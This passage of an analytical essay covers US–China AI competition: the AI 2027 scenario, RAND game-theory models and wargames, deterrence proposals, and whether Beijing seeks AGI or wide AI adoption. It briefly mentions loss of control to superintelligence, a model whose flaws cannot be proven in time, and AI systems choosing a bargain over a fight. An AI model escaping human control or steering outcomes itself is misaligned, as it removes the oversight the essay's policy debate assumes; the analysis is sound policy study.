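Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firmer forecast than the team intended. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that it does not know when anyone will build AGI. At publication it considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its medians, the dates by which it thought the event as likely as not, were later. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the individual authors' medians for an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply, ranged from 2028 to 2030.

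The speed of AI progress in the scenario matters more to the argument about China than the date it starts. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outclassing people at everything. The team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At a fifth of the speed, a two-month pause would let China catch up far less, and the committee would have years to find out whether Agent-4 was safe.

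Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it would like to happen. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, the kind of deal that the fictional president turned down in the team's earlier scenario. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but that date is a result of the deal, not a new forecast. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen calls the current path a "really scary status quo" and wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly.

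### From one variable to three outcomes

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) reaches similarly pessimistic conclusions through argument rather than a story. It assumes that states fail to set up any international arrangement that could stop dangerous AI development, and focuses on rapid progress.

The argument begins with the automation of AI research. Once AI can do the parts of this research that slow down the rest, every strategically important capability depends on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. A country that leads in this can turn its lead into overwhelming military power, and economic size, geography and alliances no longer affect the outcome. According to the paper, this makes a fast future easier to predict than a slow one, because there is only one variable to follow.

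On this view, the leader's advantage will keep growing because the best AI also makes the fastest improvements. That conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption alone. If two countries follow the same path of progress two months apart, the gap in time never changes. The gap in ability widens only while progress is accelerating, because each two months then bring more progress than the last. If progress slows, the gap in ability narrows. The follower falls further behind in time only if it has another handicap, such as DeepCent's shortage of chips. RAND has modelled competition between blocs with more variables, including how widely each bloc uses AI, and likewise finds that gaps close under some conditions and become irreversible under others.

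If the leader's advantage does grow, each superpower has reason to fear coming second, and both put the resources of the state into a race for superintelligence. The paper foresees three ways for this to end:

- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else. To do so it has to get there first and also keep control of what it has built.
- The leader, or whoever else builds superintelligence, loses control of it. Humanity dies out or permanently loses its power over events.
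- A country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme before it is too late, which starts a war between major powers.

Middle powers can influence none of this very much and depend on a superpower winning safely and then respecting their sovereignty.

Whether the follower attacks depends on what it can see. If AI progress is easy to predict, or the leader hides its programme poorly, the follower will at some point realise that it is going to lose and has one last chance to prevent this. Let L be the harm of being dominated, q the probability the follower puts on it, W the harm of a war, and s the chance that an attack stops the leader. Attacking looks better than waiting when sqL > W. Clear evidence that the leader is pulling away raises q. The leader's growing strength will later lower s, so the follower has a reason to act while s is still high. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing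 scenario, China reasons this way about Taiwan, and in *AI 2027* Chinese hawks urge action against the island once their last spy has told them how good the next American models will be.

The leading state might attack, too. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres in case the American lead shrinks.

Visible progress raises q only if the leader really is pulling away. If it isn't, openness reassures a follower that would otherwise imagine the worst, so secrecy isn't necessarily safer. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps even argues that faster AGI development could bring clarity and make the strategic situation more stable. A verified slowdown also requires each side to let the other inspect its data centres. But inspectors would learn what an attacker needs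 to know, so if the agreement broke down, both countries could be more exposed than before.

### If progress stalls

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also considers what happens if AI stops improving before it can decide a war between superpowers or escape control. No single factor would then settle the outcome, so the paper lists risks rather than giving a detailed forecast. Weaker AI could still lead to weapons that undermine mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deters a first strike. Mass automation could cause unprecedented unemployment and concentrate power among very few people. Persuasive AI could produce propaganda tailored to small groups on a huge scale, which would harm democracies most because they rely on open public debate.

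The Centre for Future Generations expects talk of an arms race to fade if AI progress plateaus. The military risk on this list is a reason to doubt that, because a government that fears for its nuclear deterrent will not care much whether the AI system threatening its submarines is superintelligent.

### When both countries would hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two rival countries would choose caution out of self-interest. In its model, each country decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because the second country can use AGI too. If either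 accelerates, both lose c, the harm from catastrophes such as misuse, loss of control or war.

Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious one's chance falls to x, below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings a loss of c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

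As an invented example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20.

| The country | Its rival | The country's payoff if c = 10 | The country's payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Holds back | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | 30 | 10 |

With c at 10, a country facing a cautious rival gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by holding back, so it accelerates. With c at 30, it gets only 50 by accelerating, so it holds back. If the rival is accelerating (the bottom two rows), holding back is the worse choice in both columns, because the rival has already put everyone in danger. Fear alone therefore can't make a country hold back when it believes the other is racing, however large c becomes.

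Given these payoffs, caution is the better bet only if the country thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the right-hand column this is 20/30, or two-thirds. If c were 200, the threshold would fall to one in ten. A shared fear of catastrophe therefore reduces the trust the countries need, and inspections can supply some of the rest. Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification for this reason, and point to nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples of rivals restraining themselves together. The second example is awkward because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

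They also let the game continue over many rounds, because countries can revise their plans before AGI arrives. In each round AGI fails to appear with probability p, and the countries earn something from their ordinary AI in the meantime. Let C be what each earns in a round when both are cautious, and F what a country earns when it accelerates alone. If the countries choose a strategy and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when

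((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Caution is easier to sustain if it brings good returns before AGI arrives, if AGI is probably some time off, if coming first is worth little more than coming second, and if acceleration is very dangerous. In the example with c at 10, C has to exceed F by only about 1 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but by 10 if the chance is 50 percent. With c at 30 the effect reverses, and the closer AGI gets, the more ordinary earnings a country can give up and still prefer caution. So as AGI approaches, governments that mainly want the prize have more reason to race, while those that mainly fear a disaster have more reason to hold back.

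The first of these conditions is hard to meet at present. AI companies with better models win more customers and investment, so F is probably larger than C unless governments penalise acceleration. Countries could also agree to hold back until one accelerates, and then punish it by both accelerating for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this works as long as mutual caution leaves both better off in each round than mutual acceleration. It also requires each country to notice when the other cheats.

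Root gets a bleaker result. In a single round, the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition can support restraint in one RAND model but damages it in the other, so governments' ability to keep adjusting their choices is little reassurance. Both models allow for cooperation once the shared danger is large enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that a complete moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest under certain conditions.

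Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in their model. It treats the two countries as identical, although the United States is ahead, and it gives c the same value whether one country accelerates or both do. They also note that coming second might be better than coming first, which would remove the reason to race. The most important assumption is that both governments agree about the prize and the danger. A government that puts c at 10 will accelerate even if its rival puts it at 30, and then the rival has to accelerate too.

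### Different advice in the same crisis

RAND's series of AGI exercises suggests that even people playing the same government in the same room disagree about these values. Players take the roles of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, according to RAND's report on a sister exercise. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. Girven, writing for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, counted 52 two-hour sessions in a year and over 1,400 player-hours in total, which works out to about 13 players a session.

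Predd and colleagues ran one of the scenarios, Two Moonshots, six times. It opens with American intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company passes a performance threshold, claims this amounts to AGI, and asks Washington for direct support.

The players first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind China's deadline and the American company's request, which they could not check. They discussed what was holding the American companies back and often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. Some suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. The players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage.

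The players' advice depended on what they already believed about AGI. Those who thought it would give the first country to develop it a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. They also took options more seriously if they might help American AI but make relations between the United States and China less stable. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The definition of AGI also mattered, because it affected how much time the players thought they had.

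In game-theoretic terms, the players saw the same evidence but assigned different values to A and c. The exercise can't show how often real officials would choose each course, because six sessions of typical size would have involved about 80 people, all on the American side of the crisis. But it suggests that a government's choice in such a crisis would depend heavily on which people were making it. *AI 2027* gets two different futures from one committee's decision in the same way.

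*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions over four years of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play about possible AI futures. It found that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and states were hard to align. People who design and run such games usually care about AI risk already, so the agreement between the games and the theory is weaker evidence than it might seem.

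### Threats or shelter

If a country that is falling behind has a reason to strike first, one response is to turn that threat into a system of deterrence, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should discourage it from trying. This works only if AI projects stay vulnerable and governments agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. The players in Two Moonshots could not easily tell whether a company in their own country had reached AGI. In Root's model, mutual sabotage also becomes less stable once countries can strike pre-emptively. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends restraint by both sides, mutual assurance and resilience.

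Frelinger and Mueller build their AGI Rideout strategy around resilience, taking inspiration from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The standard example is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and so left an enemy with little to gain from launching one. For AI, they want the United States to make its AI ecosystem harder to knock out and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

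In the inequality above, sturdier data centres lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds, and so reduce the temptation to attack. Good defences also lower L for the country that has them, because it has less to fear from coming second and less need to strike first. This part of the strategy would be worth having even if AGI never arrived. But American resilience does little to reassure a frightened government in Beijing. If the United States could survive anything China did while China remained exposed, China's L would stay as large as before, and China might act before the American defences were ready. The Cold War, by comparison, became more stable once both sides had forces that could survive a first strike.

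Rideout also has little to offer against a loss of control, because it leaves the pace of development alone.

### Whether the model assumes its conclusion

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* starts by assuming that skill at AI research determines all strategic power. If so, no country can defend itself for long against a rival's superintelligence, and the leader must eventually dominate. But this conclusion nearly restates the assumption, so anyone who thinks that factories, submarines, stocks of chips or the speed of adoption also matter has no reason to accept it.

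IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that crossing the threshold of superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good, China would probably remain a great power. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a future in which no country ever gains a decisive strategic advantage. The powers keep roughly equal bargaining strength until they reach a treaty, which superintelligent systems then enforce. The three-outcome model leaves out this future. It deliberately excludes international coordination to examine what happens without it, but a balance of power could last for some time without any treaty.

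*AI 2027* is a useful test of the single-factor model because it accepts the intelligence explosion and still finds that AI research skill is not everything. A workforce of AI programmers equal to 50,000 of the best humans, each sped up 30 times, makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns. New weapons need new factories, which take until 2028 and 2029 to build. The United States stays ahead throughout the race ending but never gets to dictate terms to China. By 2029 both countries are heavily armed, and they negotiate. A defender of the single-factor model could reply that the AI systems preferred a bargain to a fight and so never tested the American lead.

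*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the United States and China are not really racing yet, and that American companies have used talk of a race for their own benefit. If he is right, a model that assumes two states are racing may help to start a race by persuading officials that their rivals have no other choice. The paper responds that governments are starting to show interest, and that by the time anyone is certain, it may be too late to build the institutions that could prevent a race.

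Of the three outcomes, permanent dominance depends most heavily on the single-factor assumption. Preventive war depends on it less, because a government will attack over its beliefs about AI, true or not. Loss of control hardly depends on it, because it requires two projects close enough that neither team dares to stop, and a model with faults that its developers can't prove in time to win a vote.

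## The view that China seeks wide use rather than a race to AGI

In the models and games where two superpowers drive each other towards disaster, both want to reach AGI first. Many people who study Chinese AI policy doubt that Beijing wants this. They think the government mainly wants AI used in as many factories, hospitals and phones as possible, and has at most a distant interest in AGI.

### The case for wide use

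In a September 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw present methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leaders wanted an economy that depended less on cheap exports, and they expected the spread of AI to help. On this account, the race to AGI is between American companies.

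The 2026 Brookings commentary *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration rather than racing to AGI. To save on chips, they use techniques such as quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to reduce memory use. They give away their models' weights and sell services around them. They also put AI into cars, phones and robots. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE, for example, have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself, although such phones have had trouble getting access to big apps like WeChat.

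Work on adoption is better evidence of these companies' aims than work on efficiency. Efficiency is weak evidence because a laboratory that was short of chips and wanted AGI as soon as possible would work on it too. Adoption takes money and engineers that a laboratory interested only in AGI would use elsewhere.

China also has reasons unrelated to the United States to want AI in daily use. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, points to a population that has shrunk for four years in a row and includes nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people. An ageing, shrinking population gives the government a reason to want robots whether or not anyone builds AGI, and more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China.

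Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with government planners, makes a Chinese version of the argument in *China's AI Strategy*, written in September 2025. He likens American developers, who wait for a general model to become godlike through sudden enlightenment, to Daoists in search of immortality. He likens Chinese AI to an old craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs in mines, ports and hotels. Di grants that some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, work on general-purpose AI. But he argues that by publishing their models, they keep American companies from becoming monopolists and draw other countries to China's side. He compares this with Mao Zedong's strategy of winning the countryside first and then surrounding the cities.

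Di thinks AI will have effects at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution, and he expects it to destroy jobs without creating many new ones. He is describing transformative AI that arrives through many small gains instead of one breakthrough. Most people who say that Beijing isn't racing to AGI still believe that it is betting heavily on AI.

### The AI Plus plan

The main evidence for this view is AI Plus, a programme whose "plus" stands for whatever industry AI is added to. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told every ministry and province to carry it out. The council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) cover science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation, and set targets for three dates.

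| Year | Use of new smart devices and AI agents | Wider goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Above 70 percent | AI broadly and deeply integrated with the six fields |
| 2030 | Above 90 percent | The "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | No figure | China fully in a new stage of intelligent economy and society |

The 90 percent target for 2030 refers to the use of agents and smart devices, although VandeHei describes it as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. The devices the State Council wants to promote include AI phones, computers, cars and home appliances, so China could get a good part of the way to the target as people replace their old phones.

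The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinates the programme, and ministries and provinces add their own plans. Under one of these, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), officials are to choose 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" and build a globally leading open-source ecosystem. The State Council also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

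The State Council never mentions AGI in these instructions, but it does support basic theory, new model architectures and very large computing clusters, which anyone pursuing AGI would also want.

It is hard to tell how far the programme has got. The planning agency says that AI's "penetration rate" in key industries has passed 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December. In the same week, the industry ministry said that just over 30 percent of large industrial firms use AI in production, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The agencies are presumably counting different things, and neither figure measures how much of the work AI does. Zhu Keli, an economist whom Xinhua quotes, concedes that until recently many applications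 had not got beyond sample projects.

China also starts from behind in some respects. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer cites figures from a Chinese state-backed think tank that put cloud computing use at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. So AI Plus is good evidence of what the government wants, but much weaker evidence that China has already overtaken the United States in using AI.

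### Two loops

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains how giving models away might be an effective way to compete.

One feedback loop is digital. A Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, and developers anywhere can download the model, adapt it and publish their own versions. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 such versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers prefer a model that others have already adapted, so popular models become more popular, and the laboratory can build what outsiders have learned into its next release. Low prices also encourage use. In January 2026, a million tokens, or fragments of words, cost about $1.20 with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though both models had the same score on a widely used index.

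The digital loop is better at attracting users than at turning their use into better models. A company that publishes its weights can't see what people do with them on their own machines. It can learn only from what those users choose to publish, which American laboratories can read too. People who run the model themselves also pay the company nothing.

Luong's other loop is physical, and it seems harder for the United States to copy. Factories, warehouses and robots use cheap open models and produce data about industrial processes. Developers use this data to train better industrial models, which then spread to more factories. American export controls restrict the chips needed to train frontier models, but they do little to stop Chinese factories from recording what their robots do.

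Party officials have read much the same argument in the Party journal *Qiushi*. Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a government research institute, wrote in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately Grasping the Frontier and Competitive Landscape of AI") that heavy industrial use supplies high-quality data for improving AI.

Factories have good reasons to keep such data to themselves, so it doesn't automatically reach AI developers. To address this, the government lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, and according to 24 Chasa the national data agency has supported 106 industry consortia in building high-quality datasets. It is an open question whether data from assembly lines would help anyone build a better general model, as opposed to a better welding robot. Luong claims only that the advantage may compound.

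### Influence without getting there first

These arguments lead to a scenario in which an American company builds AGI first and China still gains a great deal. The AGI is expensive, and Washington restricts its use. Chinese models are some months behind, but they are already running in ministries, hospitals and ports across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Local companies have built their products on Chinese weights, and local engineers have trained on Chinese systems. Few of these countries would replace all this with a better model that Washington might withhold the next year. AI also needs machines to act in the physical world, and Chinese factories make a large share of them.

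Di wants the state to pursue this future deliberately. He recommends subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. Official policy has a similar aim but is gentler. At the opening of the World AI Conference in July, Xi promised to develop AI centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also offered AI weather warnings for 30 countries and 5,000 training places over five years. That is only a thousand places a year for the whole developing world, so for now Chinese companies' free models probably increase China's influence more than its diplomacy does.

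Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 contains many of the same facts, but Anthropic presents them as the result of American carelessness, whereas here they are what Beijing was aiming for.

The scenario depends on the claim, which CNAS also makes, that AGI brings power only when somebody applies it. In an invented example, a country's gain from AI is the share of useful tasks its models can do, multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. If American models can do 80 percent of tasks and 30 percent of the economy uses them, the gain is 24 percent. If Chinese models can do 60 percent of tasks and half the economy uses them, the gain is 30 percent. The country with weaker models gains more whenever its advantage in adoption (here 50/30) is proportionally larger than its disadvantage in ability (here 80/60).

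The scenario's main weakness is that its example treats all tasks as equally important. The extra 20 percent might include breaking into a rival's computers or designing the next generation of AI, and no number of smart factories would make up for lacking those abilities. AGI might also speed up its own adoption. Di's craftsman has to learn each trade separately, while a system that can do whatever a skilled employee does would need far less adapting to each job. If so, years of work on adoption could lose much of their value quite quickly.

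Wide adoption of AI and progress towards AGI may reinforce each other. VandeHei argues that if China caught up on models and chips, its electricity, materials and robots would let it deploy them across society faster than the United States could. A government could therefore promote wide use for years without giving up on AGI, so its intentions are hard to infer from its spending.

### The argument that Beijing does want AGI

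In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Jamestown Foundation, October 2025), Matthew Johnson argues that the Party treats wide use and frontier research as two halves of one strategy. He says wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology and open a path to AGI under Party control. In his view, people who ask which of the two Beijing prefers misunderstand the system.

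Johnson begins with two study sessions on AI that Xi held for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised the world, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The sessions show that Xi considers AI strategically vital, but not that he wants AGI in particular, and Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018.

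The local evidence is more specific. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from a post in Los Angeles. In 2023 Beijing published measures to promote general AI, and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI programme that included robots and brain-inspired systems.

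These programmes also weaken Brookings's argument from physical integration. An essay in American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought which holds that bigger language models are the wrong route to AGI, and that robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world are a more hopeful one. For people who hold this view, building a humanoid robot is AGI research as well as product development. CSET researchers reviewed the Chinese scientific literature and report in *China's Embodied AI* that the literature supports China's public claim to be working towards AGI. This month the industry ministry announced more support for brain-inspired AI and for world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

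Johnson's argument is weakest on national policy, the point it most depends on. He says that AI Plus made "applied AGI" a benchmark of modernisation, but the State Council does not use the term. It measures progress partly by the spread of smart devices, which would not distinguish a country pursuing AGI from any other with a consumer electronics industry. As a sign of how the Party-state now sees general intelligence, Johnson also cites Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's remark is evidence of what Alibaba wants its investors and engineers to believe, not of the Party-state's view.

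Johnson is right that Beijing has the means to concentrate its efforts. In 2023 the Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission, which IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California, sees as tightening authoritarian control over science. Its director is Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's most senior officials, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). The commission would be a natural place to run a single AGI project if China ever started one, but it oversees all of science and technology. When Ding spoke about AI in April 2026, he emphasised independence from foreign technology and cooperation with other countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

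### What the planners have written

In March 2026 China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, as the economist Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum. Only one phrase, at the end of a sentence about other technologies, concerns AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, translates the phrase as an instruction to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a significant national policy document.

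Whether the first mention reported by Trivium China refers to AGI depends on the translation. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (literally "general artificial intelligence"), can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Luong says that Chinese documents use it for broadly capable systems that serve development goals, without requiring them to match human intelligence. The newsletter High Capacity finds that the city of Beijing's 2023 measures use it almost interchangeably with the ordinary term for AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan already contained the same words, so either Trivium China is wrong about the first mention or the words meant something else in 2017. Johnson quotes them from the 2017 plan as proof of an early interest in AGI, but then writes that national policy at the time stopped short of naming it.

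Because the term is ambiguous, how often officials write it can't prove whether they want human-level AI. They use it rarely, but they could pursue such a system under other names.

Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out tasks for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. The report does include open-source AI. Planners evidently considered AGI worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year one. But one reader of the LessWrong post observes that officials' promotion criteria usually follow the five-year plan's priorities, so even a short phrase in it may lead ambitious local leaders to put money into general AI.

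The plan also promises "extraordinary measures", according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The promise covers quantum technology and other frontier fields as well as AI, even if the phrase sounds like the language of a race.

Speeches are a poorer guide than plans, since a government secretly racing to AGI would also talk about cooperation and useful applications. Xi's remarks in 2026 fit either view. In January he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and asked for a whole-of-nation effort, but TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports that he warned provinces against reckless spending. In February, at a technology park near Beijing, he praised the state's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το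 μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of a *New York Times* report, nevertheless concludes that the leadership puts immediate applications ahead of AGI. In July Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

Articles for Party members are more useful evidence than speeches to foreign guests, because they are meant to tell officials what to do. Yu's essay in *Qiushi* repeats the leadership's call to seize the "commanding heights", by which it means industrial applications rather than the most powerful models. Yu also says that AI is moving from passive training towards "self-evolution", and his evidence is that companies release new models every few weeks instead of every few months and that the models have become much larger. Although "self-evolution" sounds close to an intelligence explosion, he doesn't describe AI taking over AI research.

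Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The documents mostly support this claim about the planners, but the Five-Year Plan now includes an instruction to explore AGI, so "not mainly to achieve AGI" would be safer.

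### What the companies want

China's leading developers talk about AGI much more openly than its planners do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create it, and High Capacity reports that many of the country's top AI executives often talk about pursuing it. Brookings treats Liang and Alibaba's Wu as exceptions, but they are important ones because their companies build some of the best models in China.

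Money as well as ambition shapes these companies' daily decisions, so officials can influence them without giving orders. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, describes in the DigiChina forum how the state makes its preferred course the cheapest one. Some data centres that run on Chinese chips pay half as much for power. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips because it could hardly win large public contracts otherwise.

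Firms also have room to depart from the planners' priorities. The Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods on state-funded projects. Chorzempa adds that nothing in the plan stops a laboratory such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed, so Di's description of companies "uniformly" choosing openness overstates how settled that choice is. DeepSeek and Alibaba can sell useful products, collect adoption subsidies, and spend part of the proceeds on AGI.

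China could reach AGI even if its government never made it a priority. The leading American laboratories made their progress without a state AGI project. If Chinese companies came close to AGI, Beijing would have to decide fairly suddenly whether to take control of their work. Years of sincere official interest in factory robots would be weak evidence of what it would choose.

### A mixed verdict

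In *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

This seems about right, and it fits what has happened since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that AGI was not a national priority or target. Six months later, the Five-Year Plan included a phrase about AGI, which moves in the direction Johnson predicted but falls far short of making AGI central. The mix also helps explain why good analysts keep disagreeing, because Chan describes the planners, whereas much of Johnson's best evidence comes from cities, research institutes and companies.

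Wide use could also disappoint. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that fully embracing AI does not guarantee success. In her introduction to the translation of Di's essay, she also suggests that China may have an AI bubble of its own, in an economy designed to tolerate inefficiency. If AI Plus failed to bring growth, Beijing might lose interest in AI or decide that it needed more powerful models after all.

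### Signs of a change of course

Stokes recommends that the US government develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the abilities of frontier models.

| What to watch | While the aim is wide use | If the aim became AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A national network sends work to idle data centres | The state reserves the best chips for one laboratory's training runs |
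| Laboratories | Many firms compete and choose their own methods | Officials merge firms or gather their researchers at a guarded site |
| Weights | Most leading laboratories publish them | Several laboratories stop publishing at about the same time |
| Plans | Officials "explore" paths to general AI | AGI gets a deadline, a budget and an agency responsible for it |

Pooled chips are the sign most likely to cause a false alarm, because China is already pooling them. The Five-Year Plan continues work on a National Unified Computing Power Network, which Schaefer says is meant to get more out of existing hardware by sending jobs to data centres with spare capacity. This would help a hospital or small company that needs some computing time much more than a frontier training run, which generally needs a huge number of chips close together. Pooling that was a sign of a race to AGI would look more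 like the protected zone in *AI 2027*.

A Chinese laboratory might stop publishing its model weights because it wants customers to pay, so that alone would be ambiguous evidence of a race to AGI. Commercial motives would be a harder explanation to accept if several laboratories did so together and their researchers also stopped publishing papers and travelling abroad. China could keep the purpose of a national AGI project secret for a while, but it probably could not hide the power lines and buildings.

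Spending totals, like the $200 billion in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, are a poor indicator on their own of whether China is racing to AGI. According to Enikos, state-guided funds had put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies by 2023, and the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. Nearly all of that could go on robots, data centres and factory software without starting a single AGI project, so who gets the money and whether it comes with chips matter more than the total.

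## What countries outside the two leaders can do

Whether Beijing is pursuing widespread use of AI or the development of AGI, other countries will be affected by the result, and few of them can do much to change it. Analysts call the larger ones middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with significant economic or military power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on a stricter definition. The label covers countries as different as France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

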